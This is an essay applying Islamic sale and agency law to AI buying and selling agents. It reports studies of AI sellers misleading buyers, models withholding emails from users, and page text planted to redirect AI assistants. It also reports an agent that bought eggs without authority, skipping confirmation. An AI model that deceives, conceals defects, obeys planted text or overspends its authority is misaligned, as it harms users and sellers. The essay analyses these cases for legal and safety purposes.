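Suppose a seller asks $900 for a laptop that would be worth $1,000 in good condition, but he has glued its cracked hinge so neatly that it looks sound in his photographs. The price would be fair if the laptop were as it appears, but it is much too high for one with a cracked hinge. Islamic law calls this deception *tadlis*, which means concealing a defect or making goods look better than they are. The phrase "liability for tadlis" is too vague to be useful, because it can refer to deceptions between three different pairs of people.

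The seller who glued the hinge deceives an agent buying for the user. She may have a claim against the seller, unless something her agent saw counts against her. A selling agent can also deceive a buyer. If a student's selling app describes a worn-out battery as new, the buyer will want his money back from the student, who may not know that it did. An agent can also hide a defect from its own principal, for example if a buying app reads that the hinge is cracked and leaves this out of its recommendation. The seller hasn't lied in that case, so the user's complaint is against her agent, for betraying her trust.

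### Tadlis, taghrir and plain defects

AAOIFI's Standard 48, in the text that IM Research reproduces, classifies deception by its means. In *taghrir*, or deception by statement, the seller or someone colluding with him describes the goods inaccurately and the buyer pays more than the market price. Examples include lying about the original cost in a sale at cost plus a markup, and falsely saying that the item is no longer available elsewhere. The English text uses the word "verbal" for this deception, but the State Bank of Pakistan's *Adoption of AAOIFI Shariah Standards* rewords the clause to include written statements, which any rule for online listings must also cover.

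In Standard 48, tadlis is deception in which the seller makes goods look in better condition than they are, for instance by painting an old car to hide its age. It counts as tadlis only if the seller did this or told someone else to, and the buyer did not know about it.

Goods can have a plain defect without any dishonesty by the seller. Article 336 of the Mejelle, in Majalla's *Term of Islamic Jurisprudence Relating to Sale*, requires goods to be free from defects even if nobody mentioned the matter. Article 338 defines a defect as a fault that lowers the price in the opinion of competent people. AAOIFI's separate standard on defects, *SS 51*, also covers goods that don't match their description, but leaves dishonesty and overcharging to other rules. Under the Pakistani wording, it doesn't matter whether the seller knew of the defect.

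Classical jurists were less systematic. Mohamed Adil, Muhamad and colleagues (2010), in *Tadlis in Islamic Transactions*, report that the Malikis gave tadlis and taghrir the same meaning, and that most writers dealt with fraud case by case as it came up in discussions of sales. The Hanafis require a gross overcharge as well as deceit for tadlis, but Standard 48 doesn't require the overcharge.

### The animal left unmilked

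The law on tadlis developed from a hadith about milk animals. Some sellers tied up the teats of a goat or cow before a sale, so that the udder filled and the animal seemed to give far more milk than it did. The Prophet ruled that a buyer who had not known this could either keep the animal or return it with a measure of dates to compensate the seller for the milk taken.

The goat in this story has nothing wrong with it and gives an ordinary amount of milk. If the seller had never tied its teats, a disappointed buyer could not have returned it, so Muhammad al-Shaybani denied that the trick amounts to a defect. He and Abu Hanifa would not let a buyer who had milked the animal cancel the sale, but they let him claim the difference between the price and the true value. They reasoned by analogy with other wrongs, for which the wrongdoer owes the equivalent or the value of the loss.

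The other schools follow the hadith and let the buyer return the animal. Ibn Qudama argued that tying up the teats is equivalent to telling the buyer that the animal is a good milker. Jurists applied the rule to other ways a seller could create a false impression, such as staining a slave's hands with ink to make him look literate. Mohamed Adil and colleagues add that later Hanafis adopted the majority view.

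A modern seller can do the same to a laptop by resetting the counter that tracks its battery charges. The battery may be no worse than a buyer should expect in a three-year-old machine, and so not defective, but the buyer has paid for one that seemed nearly new. In that case she needs the rule on tadlis. With the glued hinge she can also rely on the rules for defects, which usually serve her better.

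### Returning the laptop or reducing the price

Under Standard 48, a buyer deceived by conduct can return the goods or keep them without compensation. The rule for false statements is similar. If the goods have perished or can't be returned for another reason, she owes the full price. According to IM Research, AAOIFI's scholars base the right to cancel on mutual consent, because the buyer would not have agreed without the deception. That explains why she can cancel the sale, but not why a deceiver should keep the full price when the goods can't be returned.

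The Mejelle also makes the buyer of defective goods choose between returning them and paying in full. Article 337 expressly bars her from keeping them at a reduced price. But if something prevents the return, usually new damage to the goods while she has them, Article 345 gives her a reduction. For example, a buyer who cuts up a roll of cloth and then finds that it is rotten can't return it uncut, so she claims money. The seller can avoid paying by agreeing to take back the cut cloth, but not once the buyer has sewn it into shirts, because the shirts contain her thread.

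The Hanbalis allow a price reduction even when the buyer could return the goods. The Pakistani wording of Standard 51 is close to the Mejelle but also grants compensation when a return is "very difficult (impractical)". A court could apply this to a laptop bought from an overseas seller if sending it back would cost a large part of its price.

To calculate the reduction, experts estimate what the goods would be worth without the defect, $V_s$, and what they are worth with it, $V_d$. If the buyer paid $P$, the reduction is

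$$R = P \times \frac{V_s - V_d}{V_s}$$

The laptop cost $900 and would be worth $1,000 with a sound hinge. If it is worth $750 with the cracked one, the defect takes away a quarter of its value. The price reduction is therefore $900 × 250/1,000 = $225, and she pays $675.

The formula refunds $225, rather than the full $250 difference in value, to preserve the bargain the parties made. She paid 90% of what a sound laptop was worth, and after the refund she has paid $675, which is 90% of the defective laptop's $750 value. The formula also preserves a bad bargain. Had she paid $1,100, she would get $275 back and still have spent $825 on a $750 laptop, so she would have to complain about the overcharge separately.

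The table shows her remedies for the hinge under these rules, assuming that she didn't know about it when she bought.

| Rule | If she can return the laptop | If new damage bars the return |
|---|---|---|
| Tadlis, Standard 48 | Return it or pay in full | Pay in full, unless the seller takes it back |
| Defect, Mejelle and Standard 51 | Return it or pay in full | $225 off, unless the seller takes it back |
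| Defect, Hanbali view | Return it or take $225 off | $225 off |

A buyer who drops the laptop before finding the glue does better to claim only for a defect, without alleging that the seller was dishonest. Noel Coulson, a historian of Islamic law whom Mohamed Adil and colleagues cite, thought this was the right claim in any case. He wrote that when a seller conceals a fault, the remedy is the option for defects, whether or not the seller concealed it on purpose.

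The main exception is a sale "as is". Under Article 342 of the Mejelle and the Pakistani version of Standard 51, a seller can exclude liability for defects, and many people who sell used electronics do. Standard 48 has no such exception for tadlis. If the listing says "sold as seen", the user may therefore have to prove that the seller glued the hinge to hide the crack, which is much harder than proving that the hinge is cracked. A careful buying agent would treat that phrase as a reason to pay less or look elsewhere.

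Under both systems, a buyer also loses her rights if she knows of a defect and keeps treating the goods as her own, because this counts as accepting the defect. Standard 51 gives continued use and unexplained delay as examples.

### Who may send it back

Under Article 1461 of the Mejelle, an agent who bought in his own name can sue the seller to return defective goods. Article 1489, in the text on Majalla, lets an agent who discovers a defect before delivering the goods to his principal reject them himself, but after delivery he needs her authority. Until delivery he is the only person on her side who can examine the goods. Once she has them, she can decide for herself whether the defect matters.

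A laptop bought online usually goes straight from the seller to the user, so the app never holds it. The nearest equivalent to the agent's period of control is the time between the order and the laptop's arrival. If the seller reports a cracked hinge during that time, the app could cancel the order without asking the user. Once the laptop has arrived, the app should ask her, since she may be willing to keep it at that price. Strictly, however, the right to reject is hers throughout, because the app ordered in her name, and Article 1493 forbids an agent to rescind a purchase without permission. An operator should therefore get the user's permission for early cancellations when she instructs the app to buy.

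The jurists also asked whether a defective purchase belongs to the principal. For the Shafi'is, al-Nawawi based his answer mainly on what the agent knew. The purchase generally belongs to the principal if the agent was unaware of the defect, in which case either of them may return it, and to the agent if he knew. Ibn Qudama made the same distinction for the Hanbalis, reasoning that no agent can guard against a fault he can't see. The Mejelle's chapter on buying agents doesn't frame the question this way, but its limit on overpaying can also leave the agent owning the goods. Paying $900 for a laptop worth $750 is overpaying by 20%, so if the user named no price, the laptop belongs to the agent whether or not he knew of the crack.

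### When the agent's knowledge counts as the user's

A buyer can't complain of a defect she knew about. Article 341 of the Mejelle removes the option to return the goods if the seller declared the defect and the buyer accepted the goods with it. Suppose a seller writes "left hinge cracked" in a laptop listing. The buyer's app reads the listing and buys the laptop, and she learns of the crack when she opens the box.

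The Mejelle has no general rule about an agent's knowledge, but telling an agent about a defect should have the same effect as the agent inspecting the goods, which counts as inspection by the principal. The seller disclosed the defect to the only party he was dealing with and had no means of telling the user directly. If she could still return the laptop, honest sellers would bear the cost of other people's careless software. Her complaint is against the operator, whose liability for a careless purchase is a separate matter.

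The case is different if the agent is working against the buyer. For example, the seller may pay the operator a commission, and the operator may have set up its software to play down faults in that seller's goods. The law can treat telling an agent as telling his principal because an agent is supposed to pass on what matters or act on it himself. A seller who has paid for the agent's silence can't rely on that rule. American law has a similar exception. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal is generally not taken to know what her agent knows if he is acting against her for his own or someone else's purposes, but a third party who dealt in good faith is still protected.

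An operator also learns from its other customers. It might know from its records that a third of one dealer's laptops come back with dead batteries. This should not count as the user knowing about her battery, since even the operator knew only that the risk was high. But a human broker with the same experience would have warned her or avoided the dealer, and she can reasonably expect the same of the operator.

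### How buying software copes with deception

Deceptively designed web pages mislead AI agents more often than they mislead people. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web-browsing agents on 700 tasks, 100 of them on real sites, in which the page steered the visitor towards an unwanted result such as extra spending or a loss of privacy. The designs succeeded against leading agents in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Neither warning the model in its instructions nor adding a second model as a guard reliably helped.

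Those systems are now a year old, and newer models resist better when they reason for longer, but they still make mistakes when a page reveals facts late. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the search results showed the true price of each product's basic version, but the version the user had asked for cost more, and its price appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6-Terra, at a low reasoning setting, failed to buy the best product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it bought the one with the delayed price. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 83.3% of runs. The seller in this test hasn't clearly committed taghrir, because every price was true and the full price appeared before payment, so a human agent who made this mistake would be solely at fault.

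*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tests software agents on deceptive page designs, including pop-ups and banners with misleading messages, and products that appear in the basket without the agent adding them. If a laptop bag appears this way, neither the user nor her agent chose it, so there was arguably no consent to that part of the sale, even if the bag has no defect and the seller described it accurately.

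*Agent Bazaar* (2026) comes closer to the classical problem of the disguised goat. In its simulated market, twelve AI sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest owner controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers saw a sample of the listings, made offers and rated the sellers afterwards. The owner earned under 5% of all revenue with three sellers and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. Since those nine were three quarters of the sellers, the buyers must have avoided most of their cars.

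The buyers could have done better by using the sellers' ratings systematically. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the scores of dishonest sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. In a market with six dishonest sellers, adding a set of sceptical checks to one model reduced those sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30% without much loss of trade.

A buyer who ignores a bad rating may also weaken the user's legal claim. Mohamed Adil and colleagues list four conditions for fraud by conduct, including that the victim had no other way of finding out about the deception, and a seller could argue that the rating was on the screen. Standard 48 requires only that the buyer was unaware of the deception. This rule is better here because a seller who glues a hinge shouldn't keep the money merely because his bad reputation was public.

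### What counts as discovering a defect

The law often depends on when someone discovers a defect. An agent can't be expected to reject goods for a defect it hasn't discovered, and a buyer who keeps using the goods after discovering one loses her rights. A person who reads that a laptop's left hinge is cracked has normally discovered the defect, but a learned model can process the same words and buy the laptop without their affecting its decision.

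Li and colleagues found 23 failed runs in which the software came across the best product but ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged an important fact. Most often it confused the list price with the amount payable. The 23 failures came from 19 combinations of model, task and type of site. In 13 of those, the same model handled the fact correctly and succeeded in another attempt. So if runs differ in whether they understand a warning, there may be no stable answer to whether "the software" understood it.

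The record of a purchase can show whether the warning was in the text the model received, whether the model mentioned it in its notes, and which laptop it chose. A court has to decide which of these facts amounts to discovery of the defect, and the sensible answer depends on whose rights are at stake.

An honest seller's warning should count as disclosure once the model has received it, because the seller controls what he writes but not how a stranger's software processes it. If the test were whether the model had registered the warning, users with worse software could return more laptops. The warning must still appear where a reasonable reader would look, so "hinge cracked" at the foot of a long page of shipping terms would barely count as disclosure.

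The user should keep her own right to return a laptop if her app learns of a defect but doesn't tell her. Suppose the app has access to her email and processes a notice that the manufacturer has found a fault in this model's battery, but she isn't told and uses the laptop for two more months. Continued use ends the option to return goods because it suggests that the buyer accepts the defect, and she can't accept a defect she doesn't know about. The Mejelle supports this indirectly. After delivery, a buying agent can't reject the goods without a new order from his principal, so what he learns then shouldn't end a right that he can no longer exercise for her.

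Approval at checkout raises the same issue. If the screen shows "used laptop, good condition, $900" and leaves out the crack, her tap doesn't prove that she accepted the crack. An operator can avoid most such disputes by showing, next to the button, every fault its software found in the listing. That also protects honest sellers, who can then point to her approval.

### Text that deceives only a model

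Some deceptive text is meant for software. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes a test in which a product review is disguised as a safety alert and addressed to any automated assistant that reads the page. The text is meant to make the assistant post a damaging review. The victim in that test is the seller, but a seller could also plant text in his own listing to win a sale. A person might find such text absurd or never see it, but a buyer's software treats it as genuine.

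Whether this is tadlis depends on whom the trick must be able to deceive. Another of the four conditions listed by Mohamed Adil and colleagues is that the fraud must be cunning enough to deceive an ordinarily prudent member of the public. Text that no human shopper would notice or believe doesn't meet this condition. But they also report al-Sanhuri's view that the trick need only be enough to deceive the particular party, given his circumstances. On that view, a seller who knows that software is reading the page can't defend himself by saying that the text wouldn't have deceived a person.

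Al-Sanhuri's test is the better one for agents. If the law treats what the app read as known to the user, it should also treat a trick that deceived the app as having deceived her. Otherwise sellers would benefit from telling her app the truth without being responsible for lying to it. The other test would also fail to cover many deceptive designs, since far more of the page designs in *DECEPTICON* worked on software than on people.

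The content of the planted text still matters. In planning their market experiments, Bansal and colleagues treated fake credentials and planted instructions as different kinds of manipulation, and the legal categories follow roughly the same distinction. A hidden line that says "an independent workshop has inspected this laptop" is a false statement about the goods, so it is taghrir if the user pays more than the market price as a result. A hidden line that orders the software to choose this laptop makes no claim about the laptop, so it is more like drugging a human agent than lying to him. Standard 48's definitions don't fit this second case well, but the reason behind them still applies, because the sale would not have happened without the interference and the user never really consented to the sale.

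Someone other than the seller might have planted the text, such as fake praise for the laptop, perhaps because he has others like it to sell. The jurists met this problem in *najsh*, where a bystander makes false bids to push up the price. Malikis and Shafi'is let the buyer cancel only if the seller was in on it, and Standard 48 likewise refers to the seller or a colluding party. The Hanbalis don't require collusion, because the buyer needs protection wherever the deception came from. Their rule is more practical for fake reviews, because a buyer can rarely find out who wrote one, let alone prove that the seller paid for it. But it may also force an innocent seller to take back a laptop because of a stranger's lie.

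### Software that sells

When a selling agent deceives a buyer, Islamic law generally treats the fraud as the principal's own. Mohamed Adil and colleagues explain that the agent acts for the principal's benefit and that the principal either knows of the fraud or could have found out. If the student's app lists a dying battery as new, the buyer can return the laptop to her, even though she never wrote or read the claim. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to care whether their software describes goods accurately.

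In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether AI models acting as sellers answer a buyer's questions truthfully. They gave six models a file on each of 15 products, listing its true features, marketing claims and known defects. A third of the products were good, a third had one or two notable flaws, and a third had several severe ones. A scripted buyer then asked five factual questions, and fixed rules graded each answer against the file as accurate, misleading or false. They also varied how freely the instructions let the model mislead and how large a reward it was promised for a sale.

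The product's condition affected the rate of misleading and false answers about three times as much as the instructions did, and the promised reward had almost no effect. Models were therefore least reliable about the products whose buyers most needed the truth. However, GPT-5.5's answers hardly changed with the quality of the product, and Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the buyer in only 19% of its answers even when permitted to do so. All six models complied with an explicit ban on manipulation, so an operator can prevent much of this deception by including one in the agent's instructions.

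*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested an AI salesperson with 20 personalities, ranging from selling at all costs to valuing the customer's long-term trust, in three rounds of questions about a product's drawback. One AI judge, which had the facts, scored the salesperson's honesty, and another, which had only the conversation, scored the product. The product scored lower when the salesperson was more honest. An operator that keeps whichever version of its software sells best will therefore tend to choose a less honest one.

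Training can also make a model less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap when only one side knew the other's limit. An AI judge rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, and all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". When the researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest.

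Bluffing about a lowest price is not tadlis, and a seller has no general duty to reveal it. He commits taghrir only in particular sales, such as those at cost plus a markup, where the price depends on his stating the cost truthfully. But a model that has learned to mislead about its limit because doing so is profitable may well mislead about a faulty hinge for the same reason. The experiment didn't test that, and Zaman and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They found that a model's tendency to manipulate in one task barely predicted its tendency in another, and the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative as a seller. An operator would have to test specifically whether its software conceals defects.

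Competition can lead AI sellers to exaggerate even when no one tells them to deceive. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers told only to compete rewrote the descriptions of real data-collection tools from an online store, and AI buyers chose among the tools. Whichever model played the seller, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools could do. With one model, the claims went so far beyond the sellers' own evidence that buyers stopped relying on the descriptions and chose by position in the list. The human vendors' original descriptions had served buyers well. By Standard 48's definition, many of the rewritten claims would count as taghrir if they led buyers to pay more than the market price, even though no person had decided to lie.

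### Hiding a defect from the user

An agent who conceals a defect from his principal does more harm than a lying seller, because the principal has stopped checking for herself. Mohamed Adil and colleagues retell a case from Ibn Abidin in which a man who knows nothing about yarn asks a spinner to bring him some to buy. The spinner secretly buys yarn from a third person, then presents himself as a neutral go-between and recommends the more expensive of two kinds, which is his own. Al-Sanhuri comments that the spinner is really the seller and has deceived the buyer by seeming to have no interest in the sale. The buyer can return the yarn and recover the whole price, but must pay for any he has used.

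The same reasoning would let the user return a laptop that an operator recommended from its own stock while posing as an independent adviser. That reasoning doesn't help her if the laptop belongs to another seller who described it honestly, because the seller has done nothing wrong and the operator wasn't a party to the sale. Under al-Nawawi's rule, however, an agent who knowingly buys defective goods generally has to keep them himself. The operator would have to give the user her $900 back, and could then try to resell the laptop with its cracked hinge.

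An operator can make software hide things from its user. In another of Zaman and colleagues' tests, a model sorted 20 emails for a product manager called Alex, choosing which to show him and which to archive or answer without him. The company's instructions pressed the model to keep one subject quiet, such as customers' billing complaints. The researchers measured how much more often the model withheld important emails on that subject than important emails on other subjects. A score of 0 means it treated both alike.

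When the instructions allowed hiding such emails, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored about 0, and the other four models scored between 0.25 and 0.72. When the instructions forbade it, five of the six scored below 0.06, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.198. The models differed far more here than as sellers, and the instructions mattered about six times as much as the number of emails on the unwelcome subject.

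For the laptop buyer, the equivalent is the seller's message about the hinge, which arrives in an inbox that the operator's software sorts for her. She can't see the operator's instructions to the software or the messages it withholds. An inspector could test whether the software withholds messages about faults by sending it made-up seller messages, half of them mentioning a fault, and counting how many of each kind it passes on.

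## When the agent exceeds its instruction

The Prophet sent Urwah al-Bariqi with one dinar to buy a sheep. In the version given in Amrayn's *Sahih al-Bukhari 3642*, Urwah bought two sheep with the money, sold one for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and a dinar. The Prophet asked God to bless his trading, and from then on, according to the report, he would have made a profit even if he had bought dust. *Jami` at-Tirmidhi 1258* adds that he later became one of the richest men in Kufa.

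AAOIFI's scholars cite a similar report about Hakim ibn Hizam in the appendix that IM Research reproduces. Hakim also had one dinar to buy a sheep for sacrifice. He spent it on a sheep, sold that sheep for two dinars, bought another for one dinar, and handed over the second sheep with the remaining dinar. The Prophet gave the dinar to charity and prayed for Hakim's business. According to Tohed's *Hadith 686*, al-Tirmidhi cited Hakim's report in support of Urwah's.

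As far as the reports show, nobody had told either man to sell anything. Hakim sold the animal he had been sent to get, and if he had found no other sheep, he would have come back with money instead of a sacrifice. Both sales turned out well and the Prophet approved, so the reports don't show what would have happened if he had objected. They also don't record everything the Prophet told the men beforehand, so a jurist who thinks unauthorised sales are void can reply that the two already had a general permission to trade.

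### The fuduli

Jurists use the term *fuduli*, roughly "meddler", for someone who deals with another person's property or affairs without authority. AAOIFI's Standard 23, as reproduced by IM Research, limits the term to people who act without need or urgency, so it probably excludes a neighbour who sells your fruit because it is about to rot. An agent who exceeds his instructions is in much the same position as a fuduli in anything he had no authority to do.

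Hanafis and Malikis suspend a contract made by a fuduli (someone acting without authority) until the owner approves or rejects it. The main Shafi'i and Hanbali opinions treat it as void, so the owner's approval can't make it valid and the parties would need a new contract. The argument for voiding it is that it involves gharar (uncertainty), because nobody knows when the contract is made whether the owner will confirm it.

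AAOIFI's scholars chose to treat the contract as suspended. They argue that jurists should save a Muslim's act from cancellation where they can, that the act may benefit the owner, and that an owner whom it harms can refuse it. Ibn al-Humam thought the contract's uncertainty made it look invalid, while its benefit and lack of harm made it look permissible. He reconciled the two views by permitting the contract but suspending its effect.

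This protects the owner, who loses nothing while he decides. The other party is worse off, because a student who has agreed to sell her laptop to a fuduli doesn't know whether she has sold it. Standard 23 therefore lets either party to the contract withdraw before the owner approves, and after a withdrawal the sale requires a new contract. If the owner approves before either party withdraws, the approval takes effect from the date of the original deal. If he refuses, the contract binds the fuduli himself, unless he declared when he made it that he had no authority.

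### A better price but not a better kind

Article 1453 of the Mejelle adopts the Hanafi rule that later ratification has the same effect as earlier authority. In the article's example, a man sells someone else's property and then tells the owner, who ratifies the sale. For an agent who buys, however, the outcome depends first on the kind of instruction he broke.

Under Article 1470, if an agent buys the wrong kind of thing, it belongs to him, however good the deal. If he is told to buy a ram and buys a sheep, the sheep is his. So if a user asks for a laptop and her AI agent buys a $1,500 desktop for $900, she doesn't have to accept it.

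Limits are more flexible. Under Article 1479, a purchase that breaches a limit doesn't bind the principal, but a departure in his favour doesn't count as a breach. If an agent told to buy a certain house for 10,000 piastres pays more, the house is his own, but if he pays less, it belongs to his principal. Buying less than the instructed quantity still binds the principal unless dividing the goods damages them. He is bound if the agent buys three measures of corn instead of six, but not if the agent buys half a roll of cloth and dividing the roll spoils it.

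The Mejelle doesn't explain why it treats kind more strictly than price, presumably because paying less suits every buyer and a court can check it by comparing two numbers. Whether a desktop is better than a laptop depends on what the user wants it for, so an agent who substitutes one for the other replaces the user's judgment with his own.

Under AAOIFI's Standard 23, buying below the limit is also no breach, but the rule for buying the wrong kind of item is different. If a breach doesn't serve the principal's interest, including a breach about the subject matter, which the clause expressly covers, she may keep the contract or declare it invalid. The agent would have to keep the bargain desktop under the Mejelle, while Standard 23 would let the user choose to take it. Standard 23 is safer when an operator could resell what its software buys, because the operator would otherwise gain from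 spending customers' money on bargains they hadn't asked for.

Under these rules, Urwah was entitled to buy two sheep for the price of one, at least if the second sheep was no burden to the Prophet. He needed the Prophet's approval to sell one of them, and he got it.

In each of the Mejelle's examples of a favourable departure, the agent improves one term and leaves the rest alone. Real purchases, however, often improve one term and break another. If an agent may trade one of the user's conditions for another, none of them is firm. Suppose the user wants a laptop by 20 August for at most $1,000, and the app buys one for $700 that will arrive on the 25th. The app might calculate that saving $300 is worth a five-day delay, but the user may need the laptop for a class on the 21st.

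### A laptop at $1,200

Suppose the limit is $1,000, the market price of the laptop is $1,050, and the agent pays $1,200. Under Article 1479, the agent owns the laptop and bears the whole price. If he paid with the user's money, he owes her $1,200, and she still needs a laptop.

Clause 6/3/2 of Standard 23 gives her compensation instead. If the price paid, $P$, is above both her limit and the market price, $M$, the agent owes

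$$C = P - M$$

which here is $1,200 − $1,050 = $150. She keeps the laptop, and it has cost her $1,050, which is $50 more than she said she would pay. The clause doesn't refund that $50 because she has a laptop worth $1,050. The preceding clause lets her reject a purchase that breaks her instructions, so the compensation makes most sense as her remedy if she decides to keep it. Ibn Qudama, on whom AAOIFI's scholars rely here, also reported the view that such a deal should be cancelled.

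The table compares the two texts at three prices, with the same limit and market price.

| Price paid | Mejelle | Standard 23 |
|---|---|---|
| $950 | The user must take the laptop | The user must take the laptop |
| $1,040 | The laptop and the price fall on the agent | She may reject it, but gets nothing if she keeps it |
| $1,200 | The laptop and the price fall on the agent | She may reject it, or keep it and get $150 |

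If the agent buys the laptop for $1,040, the operator could argue that she has no right to reject it, because a price $10 below the market serves her interest. Accepting that argument would make her limit almost meaningless. She set it because she would rather go without the laptop than pay more than $1,000, and a small discount doesn't change that.

The two rules cost the agent about the same. An agent left with a $1,200 laptop can resell it for roughly $1,050, so he loses $150 and some time. The rules differ in what they leave the user with. A student who needs the money for rent will want it back, while one whose course starts tomorrow may prefer to keep the laptop and take the $150.

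The compensation clause makes the amount owed jump oddly if the market price is below the limit. Suppose similar laptops sell for $800. Read literally, the clause gives her nothing if the agent pays exactly $1,000, but $201 if he pays $1,001. The jump disappears if the agent also has a duty to pay a fair price when the limit allows him to pay more.

For sales, AAOIFI again measures the loss against the market price. If the user tells an app to sell her old laptop for at least $400, and it sells for $300 when the market price is $380, she gets $80 in compensation rather than the full $100 difference from her minimum. AAOIFI's scholars don't want the agent to guarantee her the $400, because in an investment agency a guaranteed figure would come close to a fixed return on capital. Under Article 1495 of the Mejelle, the sale is suspended until she ratifies it, and if the agent has already delivered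 the laptop, she can make him cover the loss. The Mejelle probably suspends an unauthorized sale but makes the agent keep an unauthorized purchase because he can become the owner of goods he buys, but can't sell in his own right goods he never owned.

### Who takes the laptop if the agent is software

Under the Mejelle, an agent that exceeds its instruction when buying a laptop keeps the laptop and owes the $1,200 bill. Software can't pay, so the operator takes on both the laptop and the bill if its system found and chose the laptop. The user takes them on if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer.

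Under Standard 23, a fuduli who didn't disclose that he lacked authority takes over the contract. The seller keeps his sale, and the operator replaces the user as buyer, even if it objects that the seller never dealt with it because the app ordered in the user's name. The operator would refund her and either collect the laptop or send it back to the seller. If the seller accepts returns and the postage is $40, the mistake costs the operator $40 rather than $150.

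American law protects the seller differently, through the doctrine of apparent authority. If a principal's conduct leads a seller to reasonably believe that someone is her agent, the principal has to honour the deal and can then claim from the agent. AAOIFI applies the fuduli rules even when the owner's conduct made the person look like an agent. The operator should pay in the end under either system, but under the American rule the user may be without her money while she pursues her claim.

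### The eggs that nobody ordered

One of the few well-documented cases dates from February 2025 and involves Operator, OpenAI's first web-browsing agent. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It needed his logins to search grocery services. Although he had asked it only to find the eggs, it bought a carton and had it delivered to his door.

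The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* puts the charge at $31.43 and records that the software skipped the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required. OpenAI told Fowler that the product had made a mistake, according to his article, reprinted in the NZ Herald. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. AARP reports that the later version built into ChatGPT asks permission before making a purchase, though OpenAI acknowledges that risks remain.

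Fowler had authorized the software to search but not to buy, so it made the whole purchase as a fuduli. Under Standard 23, he could have approved the purchase and kept the eggs, or rejected it and left OpenAI with the eggs and the bill. OpenAI's promised safeguards help later users, but they don't determine who owes the $31.43.

The case is almost two years old. The software was supposed to get the user's approval before paying, as most current products do. That step protects her only if something other than the model enforces it, such as a payment service that won't release the money until she approves.

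### What the bank sees

A user who finds an unwanted charge will probably call her bank first. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, warns that the bank is likely to hold her responsible. Banks treat an AI agent like a friend who borrowed her card, so they consider the payment authorised even if the agent buys the wrong thing. Aaron Painter, head of the identity-checking company Nametag, calls this "the new refund trap" and advises users to give an agent a separate account with a small balance. This limits the loss without anyone having to interpret the instruction.

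American debit card rules already apply this reasoning to people. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a consumer who lets someone use her card is liable even for spending beyond what she permitted, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Credit card users can dispute a charge on more grounds, including that the goods didn't arrive as agreed. That ground doesn't help a user whose app ordered the wrong laptop, because the seller sent what was ordered.

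Banks can see what an agent spent but not what the user told it to do. Google's payment protocol narrows that gap by keeping signed records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that these records can show what information each participant received, but don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. A record can prove that an agent with a $1,000 limit paid $1,200, but somebody still has to decide who bears the extra $200.

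The Mejelle puts the loss on an agent that exceeds its instructions. Reversing the payment would usually shift the loss unfairly to the seller, who shipped what the software ordered and had no reason to doubt the order. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York similarly argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

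American Express has offered to bear some of this loss. On 14 April 2026 it announced protection against charges caused by an AI agent's error. The terms on its page *The next generation of commerce* describe a future benefit for eligible customers, which applies only if the agent is registered and has sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. By November, Kiplinger listed American Express as the only card company offering such protection. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* gives the example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250, and an agent that makes an authorised payment for one beside a busy street.

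That example fits Article 1479 quite well, because "quiet" was a limit that the agent breached. The difference is that the card company pays for the agent's mistake. The user gets her money back quickly, but unless the card company recovers the cost from the operator, the operator has less reason to improve the software.

### Should software try to do better than its orders?

Classical Islamic law doesn't punish an agent for getting a better result than his instructions called for, and the Prophet blessed one who did. AI companies, by contrast, are becoming stricter about agents that exceed their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble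 staying within its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

Microsoft addresses a similar concern in a draft code of conduct for its own models, described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the job, and says a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

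Some favourable departures are compatible with Microsoft's rule. An app that pays $780 under a $1,000 limit hasn't worked around anything, because "at most $1,000" already includes $780. The conflict arises when the cheapest suitable laptop costs $1,010. Under Microsoft's rule, the app would report that it found nothing. A human agent could buy the laptop anyway and hope the user approves, knowing that he will have to keep it himself if she doesn't.

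The classical permission is tolerable because the agent bears that risk personally. Hakim would have hesitated to sell the sheep if he expected to answer for it. A learned model has nothing to lose, and the operator, which does, isn't present when the model decides. The model also repeats its misjudgments at scale. Suppose an app makes a million purchases and departs from its instructions in 2% of them because it predicts the user will be pleased. Even if that prediction is right nine times out of ten, 2,000 purchases give users something they had ruled out and don't want.

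If an operator trains its model on customers' ratings, a user's approval of one unauthorized purchase can also affect later ones. When the Prophet blessed Urwah, he approved only what one man had done with one sheep, but a model trained on such approvals may learn to exceed limits whenever it predicts that the user will approve afterward. A user who happily keeps a $1,010 laptop bought over their limit may therefore make the model more likely to exceed other users' limits. To avoid this, the operator should count the purchase as a failure in training even if the user ratifies it.

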